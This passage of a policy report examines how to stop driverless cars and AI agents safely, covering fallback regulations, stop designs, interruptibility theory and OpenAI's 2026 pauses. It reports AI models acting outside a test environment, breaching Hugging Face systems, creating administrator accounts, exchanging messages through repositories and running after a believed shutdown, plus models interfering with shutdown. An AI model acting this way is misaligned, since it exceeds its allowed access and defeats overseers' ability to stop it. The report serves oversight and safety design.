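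Exemptions give NHTSA a more promising tool. A company that wants to sell a vehicle without a standard feature, such as a steering wheel, may need an exemption from existing standards. The agency now attaches operating terms to these exemptions and can change them as the software develops. It could use the terms to require evidence about the fallback, and to ask for it again after a major update. The terms would not apply to a driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and meets every standard, because it needs no exemption.

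On 31 July 2026, NHTSA also opened a docket to update its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including remote assistance, safety cases, behaviour after a crash and interaction with emergency responders, all relevant to the events in San Francisco. No chapter is specifically about a failure that disables both the driving system and its fallback, though the one on safety cases could cover it. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, and any resulting guidance will not be binding.

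### When the remote link fails

Rules on the remote link differ mainly in what the car must do without it. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to enter a minimal risk condition, defined as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, if it loses the radio connection to its technical supervisor. This is the right requirement for a single car. But if a fleet operator's back end fails, all the operator's cars must stop at about the same time. The shared network then becomes a common cause of a mass stoppage, even though every car complies with the law.

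Requiring cars to *park* without the link would be better than requiring them to stop, because a car that can drive safely to the next exit or a quiet street gains little by stopping at once. The draft Chinese standard mentioned in the previous section, which would make cars handle failed remote assistance locally, could lead to such a rule. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

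The UN texts have not settled the matter. In October 2026, the United Kingdom suggested that the forum might develop requirements for how a driving system performs "when expected remote support is not provided". The British paper separates four kinds of remote support, because they create different dependencies:

| Kind | What the remote side does | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Gives information while the system drives | The car may wait for an answer, as many did in San Francisco |
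| Remote driving | Performs the driving task | The car has no driver unless its own system takes over |
| Fleet management | Observes without driving | A problem may go unnoticed |
| Remote termination | Disables a driving feature until somebody lifts the order | The operator cannot withdraw a faulty feature |

The right-hand column is an inference from the definitions and earlier cases. An operator needs remote termination to withdraw a dangerous release, but it also carries a risk when it works, because one mistaken command could disable the same feature in every car. The UK lists remote termination among the reasons a vehicle may have to reach a mitigated risk condition, so a rule on it should also cover where a whole fleet would stop.

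### The rules against four questions

| Rule | Must the vehicle stop? | Must the fallback be independent? | Must the maker analyse shared causes? | Must the maker report a failed stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (2023 version) | Yes, if the driver does not take over; after a severe failure it may be unable to | Not under its failure and manoeuvre provisions | Indirectly, by explaining backups and their limits | Not under its failure and manoeuvre provisions |
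| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (2022 definitions and application form) | Yes, by a minimal risk manoeuvre | Not mentioned | Indirectly, by describing the architecture and fallback strategy | The maker reports on safety in service; the definitions do not single out failed stops |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (from drafts and summaries) | Yes, in defined circumstances | No explicit requirement in the drafts and summaries | Through the safety case | Yes, if the vehicle does not reach the condition; probably not if it stops in an unsafe place |
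| ISO 26262 (a standard, not a law) | Depends on the maker's safety goals | Yes, where the safety argument relies on it | Yes | Outside its scope |
| US federal rules | No standard yet | No | No | Crashes only |

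## AI agents: stopping software that acts through other systems

An AI agent has no equivalent of a car coming to a standstill. It is an AI model, usually a language model, that carries out a task through software tools, such as by running commands on a server, editing files or placing orders with another company. The model only produces text. A separate program, the runtime, reads that text, carries out the action it describes, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next action.

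An operator can halt an AI agent's loop at once by not calling the model again, but that does not undo what the agent has already done in other systems. Money may have left one account without reaching another. A job the agent started on another computer keeps running, and other agents it called keep following its instructions. A safe stop therefore has to end all work being done on the agent's behalf and leave the systems it was changing in a usable state.

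### A database migration halted at step three

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to move ten million customer addresses from an old database to a new one. The agent works through five steps:

1. Back up the old database.
2. Make the old address table read-only, so that no address changes during the copying.
3. Start a job that copies the addresses in batches, and call a formatting agent to tidy up the copies.
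4. Check the copy and switch the shop to the new database.
5. Delete the old table.

The copying job handles 2,000 addresses a second, so it will take about 83 minutes. After 33 minutes, with four million addresses copied, an engineer notices that the formatting agent is deleting flat numbers, and halts the agent in charge of the migration.

Nothing else stops, so the job keeps copying for another 50 minutes and the formatting agent keeps deleting flat numbers. Customers can't change their addresses, because the old table is still read-only and the agent that would have moved the shop off it is no longer running. The old addresses are intact, but parcels for customers who tried to report a move will go to their former homes.

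Databases partly protect against interrupted work by grouping changes into transactions, each of which is made either completely or not at all. If the copying job loses its connection halfway through a batch, the database undoes that batch but keeps the earlier ones. Copying all ten million addresses in one transaction would avoid a partial copy, but it would tie up the database for more than an hour and still not cover the formatting agent or the shop's settings.

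### Three ways to stop the agent

The engineer could tell the model to stop, halt the runtime, or revoke the agent's credentials from outside and then run a prepared recovery procedure.

| Design | What the stop shares with the agent | What remains after a stop at step three |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the model | The model, its record of the conversation, the runtime, the computer, the network and the credentials | Nothing harmful, if the model understands the instruction and tidies up |
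| A halt in the runtime | The runtime, the computer and its operating system | The copying job, the formatting agent and the read-only table |
| Withdrawal of credentials, then recovery | The database, the network and the service that checks logins | Nothing harmful, if the procedure covers every job, agent and account |

An instruction can produce the tidiest stop, because the model has a record of what it started. It could cancel the copying job, recall the formatting agent and make the old table writable again. But the instruction fails if the model itself has gone wrong, or if the runtime has hung and never delivers the message. Models can also lose track of instructions during long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports this problem in the company's own models and says it trained one specifically to remember instructions better. In some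 tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

A halt in the runtime doesn't need the model's cooperation, because the runtime stops carrying out actions. A separate process should be able to trigger the halt in case the runtime hangs. To stop the copying job and the formatting agent, the runtime also needs a list of everything the agent has started. It has to add each job to the list before starting it, because a halt between starting a job and listing it would leave an unlisted job running.

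Withdrawing credentials stops the agent at the database, much as a factory robot's stop circuit cuts motor power outside the control software. It works even if the runtime has crashed or somebody has started an extra copy of the agent. But several details can defeat it:

- Many databases check a login only when a connection opens, so the engineer also has to close the connections that are already open.
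- Some access tokens stay valid until they expire. A token with an hour left would outlast the remaining 50 minutes of copying.
- The copying job may run under the database's own account, in which case it needs a separate order to stop.
- The agent may have created other accounts. After an incident in July 2026, described below, OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

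If the agent uses the same account as the shop's website, withdrawing that account also takes the shop offline, so the agent needs its own account. The formatting agent's access should depend on that account, so that both agents lose access together. The recovery program needs a different account and should run on a different computer. If everyone has to log in through the same service and that service is down, the engineer can neither withdraw the agent's access nor start the recovery. An emergency account that bypasses the service would solve this, as long as the agent cannot use it.

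The shop can combine the three designs. The engineer asks the model to stop, halts the runtime after 30 seconds whether or not the model has stopped, withdraws the credentials and runs the recovery procedure. This works like a category 1 stop on a robot arm. If the agent is doing serious damage, the engineer should skip the request, because the agent could do more damage in those 30 seconds.

The instruction, the runtime halt and the withdrawal are separate safeguards only if the engineer can send them by separate routes. Suppose the instruction fails once in 20 attempts, the runtime halt once in 100 and the withdrawal once in 1,000. If these failures are independent, all three fail together once in two million attempts. But if the engineer sends all three orders from one control panel that is unavailable once in 200 attempts, all three fail together about once in 200.

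### Preparing the recovery

Database researchers studied the problem of half-finished tasks long before AI agents existed. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed dividing a long task into short transactions and writing a compensating transaction for each one in advance. If the task stops partway, the system either runs the compensating transactions in reverse order or resumes from a saved point and finishes the task. Compensation does not necessarily restore the exact earlier state. Cancelling a booking frees the seat, for example, but somebody else may already have been turned away.

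For the migration, the right recovery depends on where the agent stopped:

| Agent stops during | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | Delete the partial backup. |
| Step 2 | Make the old table writable again. |
| Step 3 | Cancel the copying job, stop the formatting agent, delete the new copy and make the old table writable again. |
| Step 4 | Before the switch, do the same as for step 3. After it, keep the new database if customers have already saved changes there, and repair any errors. |
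| Step 5 | Keep the new database. Delete the rest of the old table only after a person has confirmed the copy. |

The recovery program should work out the current step from the databases rather than from the agent's account of its progress, which may contain the mistake that made the stop necessary. An independent record of the agent's actions also helps. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping agent transcripts in tamper-proof storage, such as write-once storage.

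Some actions have no real compensation. If the formatting agent has emailed 50,000 customers to ask for their flat numbers, the shop can only send a second email. The agent should leave such actions until last and wait for a person to approve them. Each recovery step must be safe to repeat, because the recovery program may itself stop halfway.

The shop can test all this on a copy of its databases by halting the agent at random moments. As in the vehicle tests, 59 successes in a row would support a failure rate of no more than 5 per cent. The test should include halts while the formatting agent is making mistakes, since a real stop is most likely then.

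### Interrupting an agent that learns

If an agent learns from experience, stopping it can change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying earns a higher reward because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, somebody has to switch it off and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the reward it collects outdoors, so it learns to stay in, although nobody wanted it to. In other circumstances, an agent might learn to disable its stop button.

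Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Many agents that learn from rewards keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward they can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, they move the estimate towards a target that combines the reward r they have just received with the value of the next situation, s′. Two common rules calculate that target differently:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

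Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

The factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning estimates the value of the next situation from the best action available there, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, even if an operator forced it.

Suppose carrying a box in earns 10 points, sorting earns 6 and a forced shutdown earns nothing, with γ = 1. Sarsa values the decision to go outside at 5, the average of 10 and 0, so the robot stays indoors and sorts. Q-learning values it at 10, the larger of the two, so the interruptions do not change the robot's preference and it keeps going outside.

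Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy π, the rule by which it chooses actions, with an interruption policy π_INT such as "return to base":

INT(π) = θI π_INT + (1 − θI)π.

I is the probability that the operator interrupts in the current circumstances, and θ limits how often the interruption takes effect. θ may approach 1 over time, but it must do so slowly enough that the agent keeps learning what happens without interruptions. The agent is safely interruptible if its behaviour still approaches what would be best if nobody interrupted it again. It then has no learned reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

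"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a learning agent as safely interruptible if interruptions do not prevent it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains it with a small change, which is to calculate the learning target from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. The paper also shows that an idealised agent that no real computer could run can have the property in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

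These results concern the long run, after the agent has had enough experience of every relevant situation. They do not show that an operator will notice a problem in time, or that the interruption policy leads to a safe state. For example, a safely interruptible agent could still leave the shop's address table read-only.

The results also depend on the interruption overriding the agent's choice of action without looking like part of the task. If rain instead ended the robot's run after it had chosen to carry a box, Q-learning would record an average of 5 points for carrying, and the robot would stay indoors. Something similar can happen when developers train a language model and score every halted run as a failure. Developers often use training methods that learn from the actions the model actually took, which makes them more like Sarsa than Q-learning. Leaving halted runs out of the training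 data removes the penalty, but the model then learns only from runs that nobody saw a reason to stop.

A model may also infer from its instructions that a halt would prevent it from finishing its task, even if nobody has interrupted it before. The theorem is about what an agent learns from interruptions, so it does not rule out this inference.

A further condition applies when agents work together, because one agent can learn from another's interruptions. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) showed in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents learning separately can avoid the bias if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected experience.

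OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. One cybersecurity test of 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of automated graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should reduce how often someone has to stop an agent from outside. It also loses the neutrality that Orseau and Armstrong wanted, so developers need to check that the model does not start abandoning hard but possible tasks.

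### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work on its own models in 2026, and its documents show how long a stop can take without preparation.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What it required or did before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' access to a model built for long tasks | Before 20 July; the company gives no exact date | New tests based on the failures, further training, a monitor that reviews whole sessions, and more control for users |
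| The cybersecurity evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident | 19–20 July | No automatic restart, even for lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations |
| All work with the main model family involved | Reported complete by 23 July, with one more version found on 29 July | Clearance for each workload, with restrictions on its environment and network, monitoring and review |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | For two weeks, as announced on 18 August | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
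| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Attempts by AI agents to break the new defences, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

The most orderly stop was OpenAI's pause of employees' access to the long-running model, which had taken unwanted actions during limited internal use. OpenAI then built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model's commands kept hanging, so it tried to kill every process it was allowed to kill on that machine, but the command timed out. An agent trying to fix a problem this way can unsafely stop other software on the same machine.

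The Hugging Face incident took much longer to contain. In July, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test acted outside their test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent communicating and using the internet in ways the company has not allowed. |
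| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to an evaluation and advise that they need not stop it. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff take a compromised internal service offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
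| 19–20 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the evaluations, and they discover the connection with Hugging Face. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. |

The evaluations stopped nearly eight weeks after the first sign, 22 days after the June alert and eight days after the breach of Hugging Face began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

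The June decision is hard to defend, even without much hindsight. No customer depended on the evaluation, so a false alarm would have wasted only some research time. The July restart was a different kind of mistake, because OpenAI resumed its evaluations before it understood the cause of the problem. Staff had repaired the weaknesses they knew about, but OpenAI acknowledges that the people leading the response did not know what the other team had seen in May. By comparison, EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after a check confirms that the cause is gone.

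Staff also had to shut down what remained after the evaluations were halted. In the first hours of 20 July, they terminated six groups of containers that the models had created, removed the 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 file repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. The version of the model found on 29 July had been running for six days after the company believed it had shut the model family down. To stop every copy of a model, a company needs a complete list of where the copies run.

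### Who can order a stop, and how quickly

OpenAI's documents usually attribute these decisions to the company or to unnamed staff. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. This process is too slow for an emergency. After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

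OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes the time limits the company set. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. This rule correctly treats uncertainty as a reason to stop. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds, whereas Waymo's cars waited in the road when nobody answered.

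The halt itself can be much faster than the alert and the human check, which may take an hour. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now stop the output of models in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects internet access. If 1,000 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 3,500 actions in 35 seconds, but 360,000 in an hour. Faster detection and an automatic decision would therefore prevent far more actions than a faster halt would.

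The September incident shows some improvement. A research model reached the internet during training, and monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the wider pause seems to have started on the day of the incident.

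Business Today also reports that in a replay of the July incident, the new monitoring alerted staff more than 30 hours before the point where agents breached Hugging Face. This is limited evidence because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Cruise's claim that its updated software would have handled the October crash has the same limitation. Some of the monitors are also AI models themselves, and a monitor built on a model related to the agent's may make the same errors.

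In its incident report, OpenAI calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" to prevent, detect and limit attacks. European drone rules apply the same principle to the device that ends a flight. OpenAI has some evidence that its new barriers are stronger. It had teams of AI agents attack them before the restart, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a move to offline training environments. Outside confirmation is limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses during an earlier pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the patches.

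The conditions for continuing are also becoming more formal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. The guidelines cover training, not the later use of agents, so they would not apply to the shop's migration. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers.

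OpenAI has also said that it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. But its framework leaves that judgement to the company's leadership, which stands to lose from a pause. The board committee provides a check on leadership, but it is also part of the organisation. A separate shutdown mechanism does not help if the people who control it have a strong reason to delay using it.

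### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems for selecting job applicants, judging creditworthiness and keeping essential infrastructure safe. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to intervene or use a "stop" button or similar procedure that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state".

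Halting an agent in a safe state requires more than ending its actions. If this rule applied to the shop's agent, a halt that left the formatting agent running and customers unable to change their addresses would probably not comply. But the Act doesn't define "safe state", so providers and assessors have to decide what it means for each system.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require a backup.

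Neither article requires the stop or the backup to be independent of the system it protects. A provider could offer a button that only sends the model an instruction, and could defend it with tests in which the model obeyed. The Act's general duty to manage risks gives an assessor a reason to ask what happens when the model is at fault. But providers may assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, so nobody outside the company has to ask that question before the product goes on sale. Technical standards could address this by requiring providers to list what the stop shares with the system, as the previous section proposed for cars.

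These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety legislation.

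Even then, many agents will remain outside Articles 14 and 15, because tasks such as moving a shop's address list are not high-risk uses in themselves. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so the two articles would not have covered OpenAI's July evaluations. Nor do they apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval rules.

### When an abrupt stop does more harm

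Stopping an agent can do more damage than letting it continue if other people rely on its work. Suppose an agent that orders medicines for a group of hospitals begins to order too much of one drug, so somebody halts it on a Friday evening. If nobody takes over the ordering before Monday, several wards may run out of other drugs. That could endanger patients, whereas the surplus would have wasted some money.

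This is a serious objection to a simple rule of "if in doubt, switch it off". Let h be the harm the agent does per minute while it continues, t the number of minutes it needs to reach an orderly stopping point, and D the harm from stopping it abruptly. An abrupt stop is better when

ht > D.

In the migration, the formatting agent damages only a copy that the shop is not using yet. If the engineer catches the problem at step three, she can safely give the agents two minutes to finish a batch and make the old table writable. If the formatting agent were instead altering 100 addresses a second in the database the shop uses to send parcels, those two minutes would produce 12,000 wrong addresses, and the engineer should cut off its access at once.

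However, D depends mainly on how long people go without a replacement. If the hospitals have a simple program that repeats last week's order, and the stop alerts a pharmacist, halting the agent causes little harm. The objection is therefore a much better reason to prepare a fallback than to keep a faulty agent running. The fallback must not depend on the same model. If the developer withdraws that model because of a dangerous fault, a backup agent that uses it stops at the same moment, and so do the agents of every other customer. The result would resemble the Wuhan stoppage, with many organisations looking for help at once.

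A pause can be a useful compromise while somebody checks an alert, because a false alarm then causes only a short delay. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. But a paused agent may have left a table read-only or a payment half complete. The runtime should pause the agent between steps where possible and start the recovery procedure if the pause exceeds a set time limit.

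Organisations can measure D before an emergency by switching the agent off for an hour on a quiet day, with staff ready to intervene. The hospitals would find out whether the pharmacist received the alert, whether the simple program placed the right orders, and which other systems depended on the agent without anyone recording it. They should repeat the test when the agent takes on new work, because an hour without the agent may then do more harm.
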